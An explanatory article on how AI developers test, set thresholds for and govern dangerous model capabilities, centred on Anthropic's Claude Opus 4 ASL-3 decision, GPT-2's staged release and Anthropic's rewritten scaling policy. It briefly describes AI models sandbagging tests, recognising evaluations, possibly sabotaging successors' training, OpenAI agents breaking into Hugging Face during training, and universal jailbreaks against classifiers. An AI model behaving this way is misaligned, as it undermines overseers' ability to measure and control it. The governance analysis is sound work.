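# How AI developers describe and govern dangerous capabilities once they are found

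## What happens between a worrying test result and a release

AI developers test their most capable models for *dangerous capabilities*, which are abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. The harm could come from a person misusing the model or from the model acting on its own against its instructions. After finding a dangerous capability, the developer may keep training the model, let its own staff use it, offer it to a few approved customers, sell it to everyone, publish it for anyone to copy, or shelve it.

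The rules for these choices are mostly ones that companies wrote for themselves. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union later built on these policies.

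### What counts as dangerous

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives no such figure and defines catastrophic risk as harm on the scale of existential threats or the destabilization of global systems.

OpenAI tracks a capability closely only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible way for the capability to cause harm, and a way to measure it. The harm must be severe in the sense above, impossible to cause in the same way with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or beyond remedy. The three areas that currently qualify are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the list in 2025 because it did not fit the definition of severe harm, so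 the framework does not cover a model's skill at manipulating voters, however great that skill becomes. Other companies' lists differ. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' policies. The most common concerns were biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, while only some companies covered persuasion or a model's ability to copy itself across servers.

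In each area, developers set a *capability threshold* in advance, which is the level of ability at which they say stronger protections are needed. OpenAI has two thresholds. A model is "High" if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and "Critical" if it opens a new route without precedent. In cybersecurity, a High model could automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A Critical model could find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) of every severity in many hardened critical systems, without human help.

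### How developers look for it

Testing usually starts with automated evaluations, which are sets of tasks cheap enough to run on every new model. OpenAI's biology tasks cover the stages of creating a weapon, from idea to release, and include laboratory troubleshooting. These tasks are stand-ins, since testers can't stage a real attack. OpenAI therefore sets in advance a score that would indicate a model may have reached the threshold. To try to see the model at its most dangerous, its testers use the highest settings, the best supporting software and a version that almost never refuses, because a determined attacker may get past the public version's refusals.

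When the scores are worrying or unclear, OpenAI can order a "deep dive". Specialists may attack the model by hand, which developers call red-teaming, outside evaluators may run their own assessments, or biologists may run laboratory studies. In its answers to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI said it gave more than 100 outside red-teamers access to successive snapshots of its 2024 model GPT-4o for several months before launch.

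An uplift trial more directly measures how much better people do at a dangerous task with the model than without it. Researchers give the model to some participants, withhold it from a control group, and compare the results. Anthropic ran one for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026, and asked participants to develop a protocol for a difficult virus that scientists had already described in print. In *Claude Mythos*, a commentary on Anthropic's results, Zvi Mowshowitz looked at the number of critical failures, mistakes any one of which would make the attempt fail. The control group averaged about ten, compared with five for people using an earlier Claude Opus model and four for people using Mythos Preview.

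Whether an average of four failures per attempt is reassuring depends on whether failures occur independently, which the average alone doesn't show. If they did, with an average of $\lambda$ per attempt, the chance of an attempt with no failures would be $e^{-\lambda}$. That is about 1 in 22,000 for an average of ten, 1 in 150 for five and 1 in 55 for four, which is the roughly 2% that Mowshowitz calculated. In that case, the model made an attempt with no failures about four hundred times more likely, but the chance remained small. If everyone fails at one particular step, however, the chance stays at zero no matter how many other mistakes the model removes.

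### Why the answer is often "we cannot rule it out"

Passing a test is stronger evidence about a model's abilities than failing one, because a model that fails might have succeeded if the testers had had better tools or more time. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, since people keep developing better prompts and supporting software afterwards. A model might also perform worse in tests than in real use, which researchers call sandbagging. If testers cannot overcome it, OpenAI's framework provides for a cautious estimate of the most the model could do.

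Establishing how a model will behave when it acts on its own is even harder. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that nobody can test a model in every situation it might meet, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. As a result, tests can make a model's behaviour look better or worse than it is in real use. OpenAI found that models that reasoned a great deal about how they were being evaluated heeded warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, whereas a model trying to look good in tests would be expected to do the opposite.

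Sometimes there is plenty of evidence, but it is still inconclusive. For known biological weapons, Anthropic had named three results it would consider noteworthy. Mythos Preview met two of them, scoring 81% and 94% on two long virology tasks where the mark was 80%, and 57.4% on a virology test with images where the expert baseline was 22.1%. It missed the third, which was for getting designs past the screening meant to catch dangerous DNA orders. The wording of the threshold also caused trouble. Anthropic acknowledged that on a very literal reading, this model and many others already give "significant help" to the people it worries about, but argued that this reading misses the risk the policy is meant to address.

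So developers end up making statements like the one in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), which says the company could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had Critical abilities in cybersecurity. Such a statement describes the evidence, and the developer must still decide whether to act as though the danger were proved. Anthropic faced that decision with Claude Opus 4 in 2025.

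### Ability, use and availability

Public argument about these results tends to run together three claims: that the model can do X, that people will use it for X, and that the developer will make X available. Tests provide evidence about the first. The second is a forecast that depends on who wants to do X, what else they would need (a laboratory, say) and how well the safeguards hold. The third is about a decision, and nobody can report it as fact until the developer has made it. Someone who says "The model can break into banks, so criminals soon will" leaves out that decision. The prediction may still come true, for instance because another company releases something similar, an argument that developers discuss under the name of marginal risk. But that argument has to be made separately, because the test result isn't evidence for it.

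A developer can make a dangerous capability harder to access without removing it, by training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its answers or vetting its users. OpenAI states that reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability.

Capability thresholds cover only what a model is able to do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) discusses limiting risk directly. For example, a company might require that the likelihood of criminals using its system to cause X amount of damage not rise by more than Y percentage points. Other industries already set such limits. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Yet the paper advises AI companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable.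 The drawback is that a capability threshold can specify precisely what a model does in a test while giving almost no information about what people will do with it.

### Frameworks, system cards and risk reports

A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy on thresholds, the protections each one requires, and who decides. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework are the best known. A framework covers models in general, including ones that do not exist yet. Of the twelve frameworks METR compared, nine contained capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting a deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development.

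A *system card* describes one model, and the developer normally publishes it when releasing the model. For major releases, OpenAI promises to disclose what it tested, the results in each tracked area and its reasons for going ahead. If the model has passed the High threshold, OpenAI also promises to describe the safeguards. It reserves the right to redact these disclosures. Since May 2026, OpenAI has also kept a separate Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), which explains how its practices meet its legal duties.

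A *risk report* covers a developer's models together and assesses the danger that remains after safeguards. Anthropic commits to producing one every three to six months. Each report must cover every publicly available model, as well as internal models that pose significantly greater risks than earlier reports covered, either because they might act against their instructions or because they automate research. It must state an overall level of risk and explain whether the benefits justify it, so the company has to interpret the test scores it gives in system cards. Anthropic's specialists draft the report and colleagues look for weaknesses. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then approve it and inform the board. The report may be the only place where outsiders learn about a model that was never released.

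### How a threshold moves the burden of proof

Suppose a model produces an ambiguous biology result a week before its launch. If the company has no threshold, the launch goes ahead unless somebody persuades management that the danger is real. That person has to argue for delaying a scheduled launch, and the evidence they need may not exist.

Once OpenAI accepts that a model has reached its High threshold, its rule is not to deploy the model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The people who want to launch must list the ways severe harm could occur, match each to a safeguard, show how well the safeguard performs and estimate the remaining risk. Anthropic's equivalent standard is a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely, but Anthropic recommends this standard for the whole industry and does not promise to meet it alone.

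Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the industry's association, defends setting thresholds early because decisions otherwise become ad hoc. That seems right, but much depends on how the company decides that a model has crossed a threshold. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders from several departments, decides by weighing all the evidence and is not bound by a score. People urging caution must still prove their case if the group requires proof that a model is over the threshold. If it instead requires proof that the model is under the threshold, the burden shifts to those who favor release as soon as test results become ambiguous. Companies also write their own thresholds and can rewrite them. Anthropic, for example, brought five versions of its policy into force between February and July 2026.

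### One model, from training to withdrawal

An imaginary model called Heron is halfway through training when automated tests show it finding software flaws much faster than its predecessor. Its developer cannot rule out that it has reached a threshold.

**Continuing to train.** Training continues unless someone stops it. The company's leadership can do so, usually on the advice of safety staff, and the company's framework may or may not require it. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires tighter security but no pause for a High rating, and a halt to development for a Critical rating until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, on the company's latest models intended for deployment. The company also kept its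 largest planned run on hold. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the following month, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such run at the frontier, so that training would no longer continue by default.

Developers cannot reverse what a model does to other people's computers during training, although they can resume a paused run or delete a model they regret training. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company afterward concluded that it should train frontier models without live internet access.

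**Internal deployment.** Once Heron is useful, the developer's engineers will want to use it in their work. For a long time, there were few checks on this kind of use. Before Anthropic let its staff widely use an early version of Mythos Preview, it spent 24 hours reviewing the model's behaviour, which it says was its first such review. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research into internal use, and another before external use. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer must approve relevant deployment decisions.

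A company can cut off internal access to Heron at once, but the code Heron has already written stays in the company's systems. Anthropic's policy describes the worst version of this problem, in which a model working inside an AI company might manipulate the training of its successors or the evidence about their safety. Mowshowitz thought the decision to use a model internally could be the most important of all, because a model with badly wrong aims could do fatal damage before any release. It is also the decision outsiders are least likely to notice.

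Under **restricted access**, only customers the developer approves can use Heron, perhaps after an identity check. The developer can limit how much each customer uses the model and for what, and can revoke an account at any time. But a customer that loses access still knows about the flaws Heron has already found for it, so choosing customers carefully matters more than being able to remove them.

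A company that spends heavily to train a model usually means to sell it, so general release is the expected outcome, and a safety framework attaches conditions to it. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group receives one report on Heron's capabilities and another on its safeguards. It can recommend release, ask for more testing or propose different terms. The chief executive, or someone they name, decides and accepts the remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the group, so the group cannot block a release by delaying. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

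People disagree about how far a developer can take back a general release. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the 2025 text, treats misuse as relatively low-stakes for models that customers reach through the developer's own servers, because small-scale misuse will probably come first, someone will notice, and the developer can switch the model off. This reasoning is plausible for fraud or ordinary hacking, where harm builds up over many incidents, but much weaker for a biological attack, where the incident that reveals the problem could itself be catastrophic.

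A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model. Companies that sell access keep their weights secret by default, but Heron's strategy is to publish them, so its testers would have to persuade management to withhold a model's weights. Under OpenAI's framework, publishing the weights of an existing model calls for a new review, with tests in which the testers retrain the model as an attacker might. Once weights are published, copies spread and the developer cannot recall them.

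**Withdrawal.** A released model stays available until someone withdraws it. If there were evidence that Heron's safeguards were failing, a company following OpenAI's framework would verify the evidence and review the safeguards, but the framework doesn't provide for automatic withdrawal. Management or the board can withdraw the model, and public authorities can intervene in some circumstances. The developer can make a withdrawn model available again the next day. It can't withdraw a model after publishing the weights.

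### An early example from 2019: GPT-2

None of these frameworks existed when OpenAI first publicly withheld a model. GPT-2 was a language model that produced paragraphs of text by predicting the next word. It was weak by present standards, and some of its stories described fires burning under water. OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019 but withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters (another word for weights). It published a smaller version instead, which MIT Technology Review put at about 8% of the full size.

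In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it was withholding its model because people might use large language models to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale. It mentioned fake news, impersonation, spam and phishing. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was unsure that the decision was right. It acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work, but believed that withholding the model would limit how many did so at first and allow time for discussion.

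In May OpenAI adopted what it called staged release. It published a version of GPT-2 with 345 million parameters, partly because many others could by then train something similar, and shared larger versions with selected partners. In August it published a version with 774 million. It had by then spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Researchers at Cornell had found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had selected the samples. OpenAI expected to publish the full model within months, but said that misuse of the August version or a partner's findings could change the plan.

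In November OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model. Readers gave its text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the August version's 6.72, and OpenAI cited the small difference as a reason to go ahead. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, but OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

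OpenAI could stop the staged release of GPT-2, but it could not withdraw weights it had already published. Staging made each irreversible step smaller and gave OpenAI time to observe the effects before the next. The outcome doesn't show whether this prevented any harm, because nine months without visible misuse is what one would expect either if the delay had worked or if GPT-2 had never been dangerous. Mowshowitz believes GPT-2 was never dangerous, but he still thinks the caution was reasonable given what OpenAI knew in February 2019. By his count, the next model to start with no public release at all was Claude Mythos Preview, seven years later.

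## Claude Opus 4 and the rule of acting before a danger is proved

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with protections it had never applied before. Its policy at the time grouped protections into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. All earlier Claude models had run under ASL-2, which included training models to refuse dangerous requests and guarding their weights against opportunistic thieves. Anthropic designed the stricter ASL-3 for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic acknowledged in *Activating ASL3 protections* that it did not yet know whether Opus 4 was such a model.

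The policy required the stricter level, ASL-3, if a model reached the threshold or if Anthropic had not determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. Once the tests were inconclusive, Anthropic could only apply ASL-3 or withhold the model, although it called its decision to apply ASL-3 precautionary. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer had the final say.

After launching its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had decided to give its next most advanced model the stronger protections even if it had not yet found them necessary, according to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company's full report on the change. Anthropic therefore expected to release Opus 4 even if the test results were inconclusive, and the results mainly affected the conditions of release.

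### The biology tests

The most realistic test was an uplift trial. Anthropic recruited participants through two contracting firms and gave them up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Each group had eight to ten people. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

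In Anthropic's system card for Opus 4, the control group averaged 25% and the group using the model averaged 63%, an uplift of 2.53 times. A group using Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released alongside Opus 4, averaged 42%. Anthropic had estimated that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable, while an uplift of 5 or more, or a raw gain of 0.8, would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's uplift was below the lower threshold, but Anthropic considered the result too close to rule the danger out.

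That was reasonable for such a small trial. A score seven percentage points higher would have raised Opus 4's uplift to 2.8. Both averages had a margin of 13 points, and within those margins the uplift could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3.

The upper mark, which indicated significant additional risk, was less useful. The control group scored 25%, so even perfect plans would have scored only four times as high, a gain of 0.75. If the marks refer to these scores, as the reported ratio suggests, no model, however dangerous, could have reached the upper one.

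Every participant also made at least one critical failure, including those who used Opus 4. Anthropic regarded written plans as a much weaker stand-in for a real attempt, which also depends on hands-on skill, access to materials and persistence. Still, the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers in July 2025 and found that only Anthropic had such a trial.

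The system card gives several other results for the two new models:

| Test | Anthropic's mark | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial | 2.8 or less acceptable, 5 or more a significant added risk | 2.53 | 1.70 |
| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules ASL-3 out, above 80% rules it in | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task 2 | Same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Questions about biological weapons | Match or beat experts on more than 80% of 33 questions | 17 | 17 |
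| Getting dangerous DNA orders past screening | A fully workable design that evades several screening methods | Not reached | Not reached |

The long virology tasks tested whether a model working with software tools could complete the steps of acquiring a virus, including designing sequences and laboratory protocols. Opus 4 exceeded the upper mark on one of them. On the weapons questions it did slightly worse than Sonnet 3.7, although Anthropic thought the human grading made that test unreliable. Opus 4 beat the experts' average on the virology test with images, but Anthropic considered that test saturated because even Sonnet 3.7 had beaten that average. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models had quickly approached perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests in this area.

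Deloitte's specialists also spent three days questioning the models. They thought Opus 4 substantially increased risk at certain stages of acquiring a weapon but still made errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding.

Anthropic used considerable judgment in applying its thresholds. It could not clear Opus 4, whose uplift was within the acceptable range, but it cleared Sonnet 4, which had scored above the 50% threshold on both virology tasks. Under the system card, scores between 50% and 80% require further evaluation. Anthropic relied on the wider pattern of results, including Deloitte's finding that Sonnet 4 performed much like Sonnet 3.7. This may well have been right, but an outsider with only the thresholds and the scores could not have predicted which model would get ASL-3.

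Anthropic also had to show that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4, the next level up, which covered substantial help to state weapons programmes with moderate resources. It was confident about this. On short computational biology tasks, Opus 4 did about as well as Sonnet 3.7, and neither could complete them consistently.

### How the protections work

Experts told Anthropic that a model would contribute to an attack mostly by helping with a long process over many exchanges. Anthropic therefore concentrated on *universal jailbreaks*, which are ways of writing prompts that reliably get past a system's safeguards and would let someone extract a whole series of dangerous answers. It did not aim to block single facts that are easy to find elsewhere, such as the chemical formula for sarin.

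Anthropic's classifiers for Claude Opus 4 are separate language models that read users' requests and the model's answers as they appear, and block dangerous ones. To build them, Anthropic described three kinds of use (prohibited, clearly acceptable, and acceptable but close to dangerous), generated artificial examples of each, and trained the classifiers to tell them apart. At launch, the classifiers covered only biological weapons. Anthropic expected them to block some legitimate requests and to add moderately to the cost of running the model.

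Some scientists need answers that the classifiers would block. Anthropic can exempt an organisation from particular classifiers if the two already have a relationship and Anthropic has checked the organisation's legitimacy, basic security and record of following the rules. Anthropic continues to monitor exempt users and can turn the classifiers back on if it suspects misuse.

Anthropic assumed that people would find jailbreaks that got past its defences. It pays researchers who report universal jailbreaks, works with firms that watch forums and black markets for them, and checks past conversations with slower but more accurate classifiers. Once it knows of a jailbreak, it aims to strengthen its defences within days or weeks. One way it can do this is by having a language model write many variations of the attack and training a classifier on them. In Anthropic's research, this greatly reduced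 the success of similar attacks and helped somewhat against different ones. A spokesperson told TIME that the reward programme had so far turned up one universal jailbreak, which Anthropic had fixed. The researcher who found it received $25,000.

**Security.** Anyone who stole the weights could run Opus 4 without its classifiers. Anthropic added more than 100 security controls, partly to prevent this. Employees who need access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and their access expires automatically. Anthropic also began limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are so large, a low limit makes them slow to copy out and gives the company more time to notice. ASL-3 security is meant to protect against criminals, terrorists and corporate spies, but Anthropic still considered itself vulnerable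 to nation-states.

### Kaplan's case for caution

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that, according to the company's modelling, someone might be able to use Opus 4 to make a virus similar to COVID or an unusually dangerous flu. He also said, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky". But Anthropic could not rule out that the model could help a novice terrorist make a far more destructive weapon, he said, and should lean towards caution while this remained unclear. He noted that a terrorist using other methods might kill ten or a hundred people, whereas COVID had killed millions.

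This reasoning does not need a precise estimate of the danger. Let $p$ be the probability that the model is dangerous, $L$ the loss the protections would prevent if it is, and $C$ the total drawbacks of the protections. The protections are worth having if $pL > C$. If $L$ is in the millions of lives, and $C$ consists of extra computing and some wrongly blocked questions, even a very small $p$ is enough. The decision is much harder if the only adequate protection is to withhold the model, because $C$ then includes the loss of all the benefits of releasing it, and the company's lost revenue.

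Kaplan said Anthropic could return Opus 4 to ASL-2 if further testing showed that the stricter protections were unnecessary. The company does not appear to have done so. In February 2026, when it rewrote its policy and stopped using the levels as thresholds, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had been working to improve the ASL-3 safeguards since activating them. Its risk report that month still listed separate protections for ASL-3 models. Anthropic has loosened protections on a later model, Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), narrowing that model's classifier reduced biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%.

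However, the biology classifiers were off from the beginning on the platforms where contractors talk to models and give feedback for training. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes the failure, which lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and which Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. About 50,000 people had access. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers that ASL-3 was meant to stop. A setting intended for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging.

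Anthropic later used another Claude model to search the conversations, which flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk, but said it now considered other, undiscovered gaps more likely. It also raised its February assessment of the risk from "very low" to "low".

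### Google's alert and OpenAI's High rating

Google DeepMind's framework sets *critical capability levels*, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. It also sets an *alert threshold* slightly below each level. In 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for hacking, but not the critical level. Google thought a later version might reach the critical level within months, and sped up its work on safeguards. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro despite the alert.

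The current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026) works in much the same way. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level, with help from internal and external experts, and prepares a response plan. Most plans centre on safeguards. But if Google considers the risk acceptable and the model still far from the critical level, the plan may include changing the alert threshold. This makes sense if the alert came too early, but it also allows Google to respond to a warning by changing the threshold that triggered it.

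A model reaches the critical level for hacking if it helps with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. Before releasing such a model outside the company, Google must reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level and support its assessment with a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards are sufficient. It must also secure the model's weights adequately. "The appropriate governance function" makes the decision, but the framework does not identify its members. For misuse risks such as hacking, Google does not require these release safeguards for internal use or further training.

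Google may consider other companies' models when deciding what is acceptable. If a rival has already released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, Google's release probably adds little risk. This reasoning may hold for each release taken alone, but it makes the required level of protection depend partly on the least careful competitor. Google acknowledges in its framework that some safeguards are much less valuable unless the whole industry adopts them.

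Version 3.1 also introduced *tracked capability levels* for harm that is significant but not severe. One of them makes uncertainty part of the threshold. A model reaches it when it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that, without further safeguards, Google "cannot rule out" that it would significantly undermine human control. Google must then periodically assess the risk, including from using the model internally for sensitive work.

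OpenAI's approach in 2025 was closer to Anthropic's. In July it launched ChatGPT agent, which could browse websites, run code and complete tasks on a virtual computer. OpenAI treated it as High in biology and chemistry, which meant it needed safeguards before release. The company acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Like Anthropic, OpenAI makes exceptions for some scientists. Its *Life science research special access program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for legitimate researchers, and offers selected institutions more detailed answers.

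Anthropic and OpenAI therefore applied safeguards to the model they were about to release, while Google responded to its alert by preparing for a later model. An alert is useful if capabilities improve gradually and the tests are accurate. If the tests underestimate a model that has already reached the critical level, its safeguards will arrive too late.

### Did Opus 4 cross the threshold?

Proof could have taken a very long time to get. By February 2026, Anthropic's models were passing most of the quick biology tests it could run, so Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing them did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a large trial in a physical laboratory, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that, by the time they finish, more powerful models are available.

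Acting early let Anthropic protect Opus 4 before determining whether the model needed ASL-3. In May 2025 Anthropic said it was still evaluating this, but it does not appear to have published an answer. Acting early also reduced the pressure to reach one, since an answer would have made little difference to people using Opus 4 once the safeguards were running.

A definite finding about Claude Opus 4's capabilities would have been more useful to governments and other companies. Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would help it persuade others to act, but it found that its own uncertainty made for "a weak external case". A government considering whether to require safeguards from every developer would want to know whether a model can help a novice build a weapon. "We cannot rule it out" is little help in deciding, especially when developers start saying the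 same about one model after another.

The approach also depends on a company being able to afford the safeguards. Anthropic found the cost of ASL-3 reasonable, but warned that protections for more capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Treating such a model as dangerous could then mean not releasing it, which would give a company a much stronger incentive to conclude that the model had not crossed the threshold.

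### A company judging itself

TIME pointed out that Anthropic decides for itself whether it is following its policy, and faces no outside penalty for breaking it except possible damage to its reputation. Critics feared that companies would abandon such policies when competition made them hardest to keep. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical post published on the day of the release, also stressed that the policies were voluntary.

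Eight days earlier, on 14 May 2025, Anthropic had narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, according to the version history of its policy (Anthropic, 2026). The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders. These include employees who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights, and who are therefore some of the people best placed to steal them. Anthropic called the revision minor and published it, so critics could see what had changed, but it did not need anyone else's permission to lower a standard it was about to declare it had met.

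Anthropic replies to the critics that its policy started a "race to the top", in which companies compete to build the best safety systems. It also argues that the policy gives it a commercial reason to develop safeguards in time, since it could lose customers if it could not release new models. There is some evidence for both claims. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy, and some companies later introduced classifiers for biological weapons. Anthropic also had its ASL-3 protections ready when it wanted to launch Opus 4.

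But competition does little to reveal whether a company's safeguards are working. Anthropic gave outside testers its full biology assessment, including results it withheld from the public. Even so, the classifiers on its contractor platforms were off for eleven months, and the public found out only because Anthropic chose to disclose it.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have so far made good decisions about what to release, but in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) he no longer takes their thresholds literally. If a model is obviously risky, he expects the company to act as though it had crossed a threshold, and if a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, he expects the company to rewrite the threshold. He would rather companies honoured their thresholds even when they think a case should not count, because a company rushing to release a model will tend to find reasons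 not to count it.

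## Anthropic's rewritten safety policy and the argument that others will build it anyway

On 24 February 2026, nine months after releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic replaced the policy that had governed the release with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's obligations had depended mainly on how dangerous its own models were, but many now also depend on what other companies do. Anthropic's main reason for the change was that pausing to build safeguards while its rivals continued without them might make the world more dangerous.

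Any developer with competitors can make this argument about almost any dangerous capability, so it is important to know when it holds.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic's 2023 policy consisted of conditional commitments. If a model passed a certain level of ability, Anthropic had to apply stricter safeguards. If they weren't ready in time, it would pause development and deployment, as GovAI explains in its analysis of the rewrite. The company hoped that requiring safeguards for training and launching models would push its staff to finish them early. The policy left ASL-4 and higher levels mostly undefined. Anthropic expected some later safeguards to be too hard for one company to build alone, and hoped that governments would by then see the danger clearly enough to help.

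The promise always had an exception. The 2023 text allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to stop it. The second version, in October 2024, widened the exception considerably by allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to invest heavily in persuading the US government to act. GovAI points out that this clause was in a footnote and made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle.

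Many people nevertheless took the promise as binding, and GovAI faults Anthropic for not correcting them. In an April 2026 post, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argues that the company broke promises people had relied on, though he thanks it for admitting this in advance. The footnote is only a partial defence, because it applied when a rival was about to pass a threshold without protections, and Anthropic didn't justify the rewrite by saying that this had happened. Anthropic feared that a careful developer would pause and careless ones would take over, but it acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

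### Two columns

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, keeps the structure of version 3.0. For each of four capability thresholds, a table lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors and what it thinks every leading developer would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic says it cannot commit to taking the second set of measures unilaterally.

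Two of the thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. A third covers AI systems with enough access and independence to sabotage the work of the organisation using them, and the fourth covers AI that automates research. None covers hacking, which the old policy had kept under assessment without making it a formal category. GovAI found that version 3.0 dropped hacking, along with radiological and nuclear weapons, without explanation.

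For known biological weapons, Anthropic's own plans are close to what it recommends for all developers. It will keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, and it expects these to meet the recommended "strong argument" standard.

Anthropic's plan and its recommendations differ much more for new weapons, meaning ones that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19 and that only a few hundred specialists in the world could otherwise design. Anthropic recommends safeguards that even a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities would be unlikely to get past. It thinks this would probably require security at about Level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND, a level GovAI describes as protection against theft by states. Anthropic's own plan is to extend ASL-3-strength protections to more kinds of use, study the likeliest threats and advise policymakers.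 In 2025 it said that ASL-3 left it vulnerable to nation-states. Anthropic is therefore promising less than it recommends, and it does not predict that it will close the gap.

In a second post, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argues that if the industry column describes what safety would take, a company that does less is not doing enough. He would expect Anthropic to try very hard to do at least what it wants everyone else to do, and he reads the new policy as a plan of action containing nothing likely to bind the company.

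Anthropic changed the starting point for future protections without lowering any it already had. GovAI explains that the old policy started from a high level of protection, which Anthropic could lower if competitors were lax. The new one starts from a lower level, which Anthropic will raise if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. If a model becomes dangerous before its safeguards are ready, work now continues by default until someone decides to stop it, whereas under the old policy it would have stopped until someone invoked the exception.

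Anthropic now publishes risk reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap in place of the promise. The roadmap lists goals that Anthropic will grade itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. Anthropic reported that by April it had met two of them by launching research projects on unusually strong security and completing an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards.

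### Why Anthropic preferred an honest plan to a strict one

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, thinks the earlier strategy of making specific commitments was a mistake. According to GovAI's summary, part of the reasoning is that the old policy discouraged candour, because declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause.

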